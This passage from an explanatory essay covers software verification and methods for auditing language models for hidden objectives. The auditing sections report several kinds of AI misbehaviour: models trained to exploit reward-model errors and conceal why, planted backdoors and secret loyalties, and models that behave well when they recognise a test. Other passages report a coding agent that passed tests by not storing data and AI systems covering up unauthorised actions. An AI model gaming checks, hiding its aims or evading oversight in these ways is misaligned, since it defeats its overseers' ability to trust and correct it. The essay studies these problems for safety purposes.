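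| Follows the full rule, but pauses for a second if the stored password begins with A | Passes | Passes |

A stronger Q would catch the second program. It could require the full rule, and the two forms would then agree on every year up to 9999. The third program would still pass, because 48,213 is outside P.

People often choose the weaker form because it captures what they care about. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program whose developers proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. Anyone would want this property, but a program that doesn't compress at all also has it, as does one that adds the user's name to every compressed file and removes it on decompression.

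The exact form rules out extra outputs, but f(x) is only the program's answer. The fourth program in the table gives away part of a password through its timing, and memory or power use can leak information in the same way. Engineers call these unintended leaks side channels. The proof would catch a program that saves each question to a file only if the mathematical model of the program includes the disk. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* gives side channels as the reason to treat formal verification as one layer of defence among several. A proof shows that the program matches its specification, but an attacker can still use a side channel or a difference between the specification and the world.

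### CryptOpt and Fiat Cryptography

Exact specifications work very well in cryptography. To set up a secure connection, a browser has to multiply and square very large numbers and take remainders after dividing by a fixed prime. Experts used to write this code by hand in assembly language, the instructions a chip runs directly, because compilers produced slower code. Their mistakes sometimes caused security problems.

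Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *CryptOpt*, replaced the expert with a random search. It builds on Fiat Cryptography, an earlier system that generates such arithmetic with a proof of correctness and whose code all major browsers use. The process has five steps:

1. Fiat Cryptography takes a general program for the arithmetic, already proved correct, and a particular prime. It produces a list of simple operations with no branches. This list is the reference.
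2. CryptOpt turns the list into assembly code. It picks the order of the operations at random, as far as they don't depend on each other's results, and picks a suitable instruction for each one.
3. It changes one of these choices at random, by moving an operation or swapping an instruction for another that does the same job.
4. It runs the old and new versions many times on the real chip, in random order, and keeps the new one unless its median time is worse.
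5. After 200,000 changes, a separate checker compares the final code with the reference.

The first 20,000 changes go to 20 different starting programs, and only the fastest of these continues.

The checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. If the reference computes (a + b) + c and the evolved code computes (c + b) + a, the checker flattens each into a single sum and sorts the terms, which gives a + b + c both times. It accepts the code only if all the outputs match. A checker like this could reject correct code it fails to recognise as equal. The researchers designed it to handle the changes the search makes, so in normal operation it should accept every result.

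They also proved the checker correct, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), so nobody has to trust the search. A bug in the search could produce slow code or make the checker reject the result, but it couldn't get wrong code accepted.

Nobody needs to understand the resulting evolved code. Like Thompson's search, this search exploits the physical quirks of a particular chip, but here the quirks can affect only the code's speed. On another chip with the same instructions, the code may run more slowly but will still give the right answers.

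The table shows results for multiplication with five of the nine primes in the study. A speed of 1.25 means the evolved code ran 1.25 times as fast as the compiler's version of the same reference. The figures are averages over several chips.

| Prime used in | Instructions | Speed against Clang | Speed against GCC | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly1305 | 73 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.07 seconds |
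| Curve25519 | 173 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.29 seconds |
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 228 | 1.80 | 2.62 | 1.78 seconds |
| P-521 | 575 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 3.14 seconds |
| SIKEp434 | 968 | 1.70 | 2.43 | 315 seconds |

Across all the functions and ten chips, the mean speedup was 1.40 over Clang and 1.74 over GCC. For two of the longer functions, the search produced slightly slower code than GCC, perhaps because a single small change to a long program makes too little difference to measure. The gains also shrink in a complete cryptographic operation. Putting the evolved code into OpenSSL's fastest hand-written version increased the running time for Curve25519 from 455,000 processor cycles to 461,000, but reduced it for the Bitcoin curve from 547,000 to 527,000. On the three newest Intel chips in the study, the versions with evolved code were the fastest for both curves.

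Besides giving correct answers, the code must restore the registers it borrowed and leave all other memory untouched to satisfy the theorem, so a version that also copied a secret key elsewhere in memory would fail. This rules out one kind of extra function, whoever or whatever wrote the code. The stack, a program's scratch space, is an exception. The theorem requires it to be intact and the right size afterwards but doesn't restrict its contents, so intermediate values may stay there until something overwrites them. If an attacker can read leftover data in memory, secrets can leak, as happened with Heartbleed.

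The theorem doesn't cover timing either. Kuepper and colleagues give a good separate argument, which Coq didn't check, that the reference has no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets, and that none of the search's changes can introduce any.

The method also needs a reference. When the researchers applied the search to code from Bitcoin's own library, the result ran about 4% faster than the library's hand-written assembly, but they couldn't verify it because that code had no matching Fiat Cryptography version. *CRYPTONITE* (2025) also starts from proved Fiat Cryptography programs, and it searches for hardware designs by applying verified rewriting to them.

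### Proof as a fitness function

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who worked on both projects, thinks the combination could be useful far beyond cryptography. Natural selection may take an animal's whole lifetime to test its fitness. Animals can judge each other faster by signals, but signals can hide serious flaws, and so can software tests. A proof covers every situation the program might meet. Anyone can check it quickly with a computer, even if the proof was hard to find and they don't trust its author. Chlipala proposes having a language model suggest the variants and a verified checker vet them, so that the variants can be creative without anyone having to trust the model.

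A checker that returns only yes or no gives a search as little guidance as GenProg's single failing test did. In CryptOpt, all the guidance comes from speed measurements. Its changes are designed to keep the code correct, and the checker runs once, at the end. But a search that has to find correct behaviour from scratch needs a way to score partial success.

Researchers were applying model checking to this problem long before language models could write programs. In model checking, a computer examines every state a finite system can reach, then either confirms a property or gives a counterexample. Johnson (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking*, evolved the controller of a coffee machine. The specification was eight logical statements, such as that the machine must reset after serving coffee, and fitness was the number of statements satisfied. Some statements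 were easier intermediate goals, such as that the machine could reset, rather than that it must. The search satisfied all eight statements in 25 of 30 runs. For a machine that also sold tea, with 17 statements, no run satisfied them all, although seven reached 16.

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, scored programs more finely, using four levels for each property that ranged from no run of the program satisfying it to every run satisfying it. Their main task was mutual exclusion, in which two programs share something only one may use at a time, such as a printer. Two programs that never print would meet the requirement that they never use the printer together, so Katz and Peled also required that a program waiting for its turn eventually gets it. Their search found a solution much like Dekker's famous one, and others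 that they thought might be simpler than the textbook version.

Model checking worked because there were exactly two programs and a few shared bits. No general procedure can decide such properties for an unlimited number of programs, or for sorting lists of any length. Katz and Peled therefore checked many fixed sizes and accepted a candidate that passed them all. They describe this as a generalised form of testing, so an accepted candidate could still fail at a size they did not check.

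Chlipala says the larger plan can work only if someone writes the right specification and the tools for finding proofs can handle real software.

### Writing the right specification

Chlipala warns that proving the wrong rule can leave people worse off than before, because it gives them false confidence. Requirements are also easy to leave out. In another of Lorica's examples, a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database passed every test. A proof would have ruled this out only if someone had written down that the database must keep the data people put in it.

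Specialists make such omissions too. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications for language models to satisfy with code and proofs. In a random sample, they found a handful that a trivial program could meet. Some had lost a condition in translation between languages, and others had never fully captured their written descriptions.

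*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't expose a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. When the reference algorithm was hard to verify, the agents sometimes wrote a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is good engineering if the specifications cover everything that matters, but otherwise the simpler algorithm can lose behavior that they omit.

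An exact specification avoids the gap if a good reference exists. For a port, the original program can serve as the reference, so Lockwo's NetHack and the Rust version of Bun could in principle have exact specifications. But code that exactly matches its reference also reproduces the reference's mistakes, and Sumner wanted to fix many of Bun's. A new program has no original to match, so its reference has to be created. If an agent writes the program and then derives the reference from it, the two will agree whatever the program does.

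Boris Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of Anthropic's agent software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, agree that the bugs were real. But they argue that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because even as proofs get easier to produce, people still have to choose what to prove and how to model the program.

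Chlipala accepts that work and argues that it should replace reading code. If an organisation keeps its requirements in formal logic, software can regenerate all its programs whenever a requirement changes, without anyone auditing the result. Requirements in ordinary language are too ambiguous for this. The proposal is attractive for requirements that change slowly and that experts can state precisely, such as who may read a file. It is less convincing when programmers discover what they want only while writing the code.

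Someone also has to check that the proof is about the program that will run. In the proof language Lean, a programmer can attach different code to a function, so that the computer runs that code instead of the version in the proof. Ye and colleagues screened for this trick and for agents that added a convenient assumption and used it in the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. It also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a proof checker accept something false. Reviewers have much less to check when looking for such flaws than when reading a million lines of unread code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but unimpressed by the label "formally verified", since people use it for very different things and verified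 systems can still have bugs.

### Whether proofs can keep up

For decades, few software projects could justify the effort that formal proof required. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cites two landmark exceptions, the C compiler CompCert and the operating system kernel seL4, which experts proved correct.

Language models have quickly become able to write some code along with a proof that it meets its specification. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported that models did this for 82% of specifications in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust. The rate was 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof itself. Most of these tasks involved a single function.

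By July 2026, Kan, Kan and Ertel had used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 318 theorems in a Coq library (*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, 2026). Earlier systems based on language models had proved barely one in eight. Writing a whole program along with its proofs remained harder. In August, Ye and colleagues published 43 such projects, containing 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The best agent fully solved 27 projects, and ten were solved by none of the agents. The failures clustered on properties that involve several parts of a program. Agents tried to prove each property separately, without first proving results that several proofs could use. They also rewrote one part of a program in ways that broke the proofs of another.

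In the largest result so far, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on many generated inputs to find crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the work turned those tests into specifications. A test that searched for inputs that cause a crash became a theorem that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes one. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so compiler errors can't invalidate them. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the earlier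 testing had missed.

A proof checker can check the 180 million lines of proof, so no person has to read them. The theorems are the "at least this" kind, with P limiting the size of the input and Q ruling out memory errors. A proof like this would probably have exposed Heartbleed, in which OpenSSL read past the end of a message, provided one of the original tests exercised the heartbeat code. It would not have exposed Log4Shell, which involved no memory error. A library that secretly kept a copy of everything it processed could also satisfy the theorem. OpenNET mentions a stronger result from the same project, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

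### What network verifiers can prove

Neural networks are formulas, so people can prove things about them too. The three units from the previous section, which detect the year 48,213, are small enough to do by hand:

t = r(x − 48,212) − 2 × r(x − 48,213) + r(x − 48,214)

Suppose someone wants to prove that t is 0 for every year from 2000 to 2100. A single short calculation shows that every unit's input is negative throughout that range, so every unit outputs zero and t is 0.

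For the years 49,000 to 50,000, a crude method finds the range of each unit separately. The first lies between 788 and 1,788, the second between 787 and 1,787, and the third between 786 and 1,786. Combining the extremes shows only that t is between −2,000 and 2,000. A better method uses the fact that all three units are on throughout the range, which means each r(z) equals z. The x's and the constants then cancel, so t is exactly 0.

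A range that includes 48,213 is harder to verify because the units switch on partway through it. The verifier has to consider the combinations of undecided units being on or off, and n units can have up to 2ⁿ of these. Three units have at most eight, and checking them all reveals the trigger, which structural coverage could not do. With thousands of units, checking them all can take far too long.

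The other difficulty is stating what to prove. "This photograph shows a runway" has no definition in logic, so verifiers often prove local robustness instead. For a particular photograph x₀ and a small number ε, the claim is:

for every x: if no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network gives x and x₀ the same label

This is an "at least this" specification in which P allows only tiny changes to one picture, x₀. A proof of it rules out every trigger within that range of changes, but none outside it. If the network labels x₀ wrongly, the proof shows that it labels all the neighbouring pictures wrongly too.

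Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that existing methods proved either local properties like this or general results about training procedures, and that the computation they required tended to grow too fast with network size. They wanted proofs about how a particular network behaves over all its inputs.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

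They proposed working out how a network does its task and using that knowledge to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. That proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but its length grows enormously as the lists get longer. The researchers studied the weights and found a simple mechanism. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, then copies the one that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

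This allowed shorter proofs. One checks only lists with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other, and uses the worst of those results to bound the rest. Others use more of the mechanism and skip still more cases:

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
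| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees a much lower accuracy, although the networks are just as accurate as before.

The lost accuracy comes from parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call the resulting errors structureless. They look like noise and do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. If twenty parts each add or subtract 1 at random, the total is typically four or five away from zero, but without further information a proof must allow for 20. The problem gets worse as errors pass through more parts, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero. This compounding is the researchers' main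 doubt about using the method on larger networks.

Researchers have since used compact proofs to judge explanations as well as networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed level of performance. A good explanation gives a high guarantee with little computation, which distinguishes it from one that merely sounds right. The paper also cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

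These guarantees are averages over all inputs, which limits what they can reveal about unintended functions. A guarantee of 95.3% allows wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists and doesn't identify them. Even a guarantee of 99.99% would allow wrong answers on 1,677 lists, and one list is enough for a planted trigger.

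## Auditing trained networks for functions nobody specified

A proof or a run-time monitor starts from a property that someone has written down. An audit looks for behaviour or aims that a finished system's requirements don't mention, so the auditor has no such property to start from. Verification ends when the checker accepts the proof, but an auditor who has found nothing can always look somewhere else and has to decide when to stop.

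An auditor can also raise false alarms, because any large network sometimes does odd things and the requirements don't settle which of them matter. Judging an audit method therefore requires measuring both how often it finds a function that is there and how often it flags a system with nothing wrong.

### Recurring parts in evolved programs

Researchers in genetic programming met a small version of this problem when they tried to read the programs they had evolved. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs that find a given number in a list. To get fast programs for sorted lists, they allowed only about log₂ n rounds of work for a list of n numbers, or seven rounds for 100 numbers. Of 50 runs, 35 produced a program that made no errors on lists of up to 5,000 numbers. These programs had 42 to 244 parts and were hard to follow.

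The researchers simplified one of them by hand from 50 parts to 14 and recognised binary search, the textbook method of repeatedly halving the range where the number could be. One step pointed the program at the far end of the range for no obvious reason, but it was needed when only two places were left and the number was in the second. A program for unsorted lists calculated a midpoint, which looked sensible but had no effect on the answer. Someone deleting whatever looked useless could easily have removed the step that was needed and kept the midpoint calculation.

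Their system, G-PEA (GP Post-Evolutionary Analysis), automates part of this reading. It scores how similarly two pieces of code behave, even when they aren't equivalent, then groups similar pieces from many independently evolved solutions. A piece that recurs across solutions probably does something the task needs. The method takes advantage of having many different programs that meet the same requirements, which is usually a problem.

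The recurring pieces are less interesting to an auditor, though, because a function that one run picked up by accident would be in the remainder, mixed with the junk. G-PEA can shrink that remainder, but a quirk that the scoring encourages in every run would also recur and look essential.

### Anthropic's auditing game

A trained network has no readable pieces to group. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could audit one anyway. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

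The objective concerned the model's own training. Developers often train chatbots with a second network, a reward model, which is itself trained to imitate people's judgements of answers. The chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is therefore a fitness function, and a chatbot can learn to exploit its errors.

The researchers who prepared the model, called the red team, started from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

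1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette.
2. They trained the model on generated documents, such as blog posts and academic papers, that described these errors as real.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
4. Alongside this, they trained it never to admit why it behaved this way. Without that training, it readily said that it wanted a high score.
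5. They tested it on the other five errors, and on new ones that they described to it only during the test. It exploited those too.

The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the documents described them as favoured by reward models. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five. The red team took this as evidence of an objective, concluding that the model had a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favoured.

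The auditing teams knew none of this. Three could search a representative sample of the training data, while the fourth could only send queries to the model, as a customer would. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other bad behaviours with the same cause.

Chatting with the model turned up plenty of quirks, but they were hard to interpret. Asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, such a model might reply that chocolate adds depth of flavour. The teams also tried less direct methods:

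| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to rate its own character | It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy |
| Writing the start of its answer, as if it were making private notes on what to leave out | It sometimes continued that it should avoid mentioning reward models |
| Examining its internal activity with sparse autoencoders | Descriptions of its quirks were linked to training documents about reward-model errors |

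A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept a person can recognise.

Three teams gave the correct answer, each by finding the very small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read off the full list or prompt the model for all its information on the subject. The team without the data failed.

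Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, and note that a real fault may not be explained by any small set of documents. A later study of eight techniques, by researchers who knew the answer, also found the training data very useful. But keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to search for, and an auditor usually doesn't.

One of the more surprising techniques was to have the model write both sides of a conversation. It had learned to keep its secret only when writing as the assistant. In one exchange, the simulated user asked about "the Oxford study on AI biases", a fictional study from the training documents. Marks later commented that this version of the technique was only marginally effective, and that having the model narrate about the assistant worked much better.

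Marks also warned that the documents may have made the secret easier to extract. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about the reward-model errors in 2.4% of its texts. Marks expected that this figure would have been close to zero if the red team had mixed the documents into the model's original training. Another commenter suspected that much of the method would stop working if a model learned a hidden behaviour through reinforcement learning, where nobody writes a description of it. Accidental functions, such as the pulse response of Thompson's circuit, often arise from scoring alone.

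### Training data that look harmless

The three successful teams could see the cause of the fault once they found the right documents. Later work shows that the cause isn't always visible this way. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data can pass an automated screen, similar to those Anthropic uses, and still make a small research model misaligned. The screen is one of several defences, and no one deployed the resulting models.

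Checking each batch of data separately can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples can have little effect as one training set and create a backdoor as part of another. An auditor who trained a model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore get a reassuring result that didn't hold for the full training set.

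Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another when developers train the second on the first one's answers. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites experiments in which this happened even after filtering had removed the documents that obviously showed the trait. It also presents a method that could identify the planted trait in a controlled test, so such data may still contain detectable traces. These results show that clean-looking data is weak evidence of a clean model, but they all come from experiments designed to produce the effect, so they don't show how often it happens with ordinary data.

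### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

The auditing game used one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56, all built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many conversations, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, may appear only in particular contexts. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained one copy of each version not to confess using a milder method, and another copy using a stronger one, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

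The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits with a correct guess |
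|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of many different answers | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. The last three tools use a helper model to write a wide range of prompts and run them all. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

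Results differed greatly between the two ways of planting a behaviour, which the averages don't show. For models trained on descriptions, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. The tools helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and gave little benefit after the stronger training. This supports Marks's worry that documents describing a behaviour make it easier to find.

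Tools that read or alter the models' internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, and on models trained on demonstrations they made almost no difference. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or had the evidence but didn't guess correctly from it. A better auditor might therefore get more out of the same tools.

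### What a clean report is worth

These success rates don't account for false alarms. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the agent was told to look for one, and an audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones counted as a success. A company auditing its own model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and would have to investigate all ten guesses.

For a claim of absence, what matters is how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour. Let s be the chance that the audit finds it if it is there, and f the chance that the audit raises an alarm about a model without one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the behaviour is there despite a clean report is

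p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that p is 10% and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The agent's success rates then give very different answers, depending on the behaviour:

| Rate from the benchmark | s | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-welfare behaviour, chat alone (60 of 64 audits) | 94% | 0.7% |
| Average over all behaviours, best tool | 58% | 4.5% |
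| Deferring to users, chat alone (17 of 64 audits) | 27% | 7.5% |

If the auditor also flagged half of all clean models, the middle figure would rise from 4.5% to 8.5%, and the company would learn almost nothing from a clean report.

The right tool depends on what kind of behaviour the model might have, which the auditor doesn't know. Changing tools can make one kind easier to find and another harder. The Petri summaries raised the agent's successes on deferring to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered them on animal welfare from 60 to 37. Using several tools should help, although each one may add false alarms.

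### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Auditors who have an earlier version of a model can shorten the search by looking for what has changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a language model before and after further training. A neuron computes a single number from its inputs, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's internal state.

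The method was tried on models with backdoors and other deliberately trained faults. It helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, including from the weights alone, without first needing a prompt that triggered them. This is an advantage over testing, because a trigger that no tester would guess must still be stored in the weights.

The method resembles Lockwood's comparison of a game's hidden state with the original, but in that case the original supplied the right values. A difference between two versions of a model may be an improvement. The comparison also can't reveal a function that both versions have. A model gets most of its abilities from its original training, and the only earlier version to compare it with at that point is a network of random weights.

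### Behaviours nobody planted

Researchers plant behaviours because they need to know the right answer to grade an audit. It is unclear whether this makes the audits too easy or too difficult. A planted behaviour usually has a short description that a judge can compare with a guess, and the training may leave traces, such as the 2.4% of texts in the auditing game. But researchers also trained the models not to confess the planted behaviours, and an accidental function would not normally come with such training.

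An accidental function may also have no short description. An auditor could easily guess "flatters the user", but a tendency that depends on a combination of wording, topic and length might take a page to describe, and ten guesses could each capture only part of it.

Audits have exposed some behaviour that nobody planted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Like Ofria's self-copying programs, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's interpretability researchers identified the internal activity that went with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed this recognition,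 so the true rate could be different.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates such activity into words. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first copy turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. The second copy can do this well only if the text contains much of the information in the numbers. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

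On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with other tools. They could succeed even without the training data, which the team that failed in the 2025 game had also lacked. But the translator is itself a network selected for its score, and its training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so its text can be useful to the second copy and still mislead a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings about Claude by independent methods.

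In these cases the auditors had some idea of what to look for. A score of exactly 0% was suspicious, and models that recognise tests were a known problem. The same is true of people who build monitors for known kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that detectors can pick it up as the model works.

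Without that head start, results can be much worse. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A steering direction based on six general questions worked no better than random directions. One based on the trigger worked better, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

### Reading every neuron

To show that a network has no unwanted function, an auditor would have to account for everything in it. Until recently that looked hopeless, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the concepts, but an audit of the autoencoder's output can miss whatever it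 failed to reproduce from the original network.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons in trained networks are mostly understandable as they are. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these outputs had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

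On this account, most of the apparent mixtures arise because neurons start detecting related things as they develop. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata offers the percentages as a rough guide and warns that they depend on the chosen thresholds, such as how many weak responses to count.

Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations in terms of neurons can need no more parts than those in terms of autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

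If these results hold up, they make audits much more practical, because an auditor who suspects that a network has a particular function can look directly at the neurons involved. Showing that a function is absent requires more evidence than that.

One difficulty is the number of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model could do without about 92% of the neurons they tested at each token, with only a 2.9% rise in its prediction error. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within each family of conventional models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

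| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If 2% of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model were not understood, about 5,700 would be unexplained at each token. Three units were enough to detect the year 48,213.

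The discarded neurons matter too. Dropping them raises the average error only slightly, but as with compact proofs, a low average error doesn't rule out behavior that only a rare input triggers.

Descriptions of neurons also depend on the text researchers use to produce them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to Goodfire's results by asking which prompts an explanation covers, because the original hope was to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. If a neuron has a second function that no sampled text triggers, its description will leave that function out. A description can even miss a function that the text does trigger. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron was active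 didn't mention John.

A complete list of parts also doesn't explain what they do together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons generally represented related concepts, so someone who already knew the fact could see how the model recalled it. But an auditor looking for an unknown function would have to start with hundreds of thousands of sensible-looking neurons and find a combination that does something nobody wanted.

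A test can also wrongly show that a function is gone. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and then check that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. They learned more from examining the neurons than from asking questions, but they knew which knowledge to look for.

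In some kinds of network, someone may be able to plant a function that no practical method can detect. Theoretical results in cryptography show that this is possible if certain computing problems are as hard as cryptographers assume, which nobody has proved.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from what Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

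Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text works well enough to be useful. Lindsey also says the team doesn't want to wait because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why.

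These investigations are easier than an open-ended audit because they start from a known event. An investigator can ask what the model represented internally when it acted, without having to explain the rest of the network.

Anthropic also uses the translation tools in monitors that run while its models are in use, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Like run-time assurance on an aircraft, such a monitor could catch an unwanted function that every earlier audit had missed, but only if it classified the internal activity as a sign of trouble.
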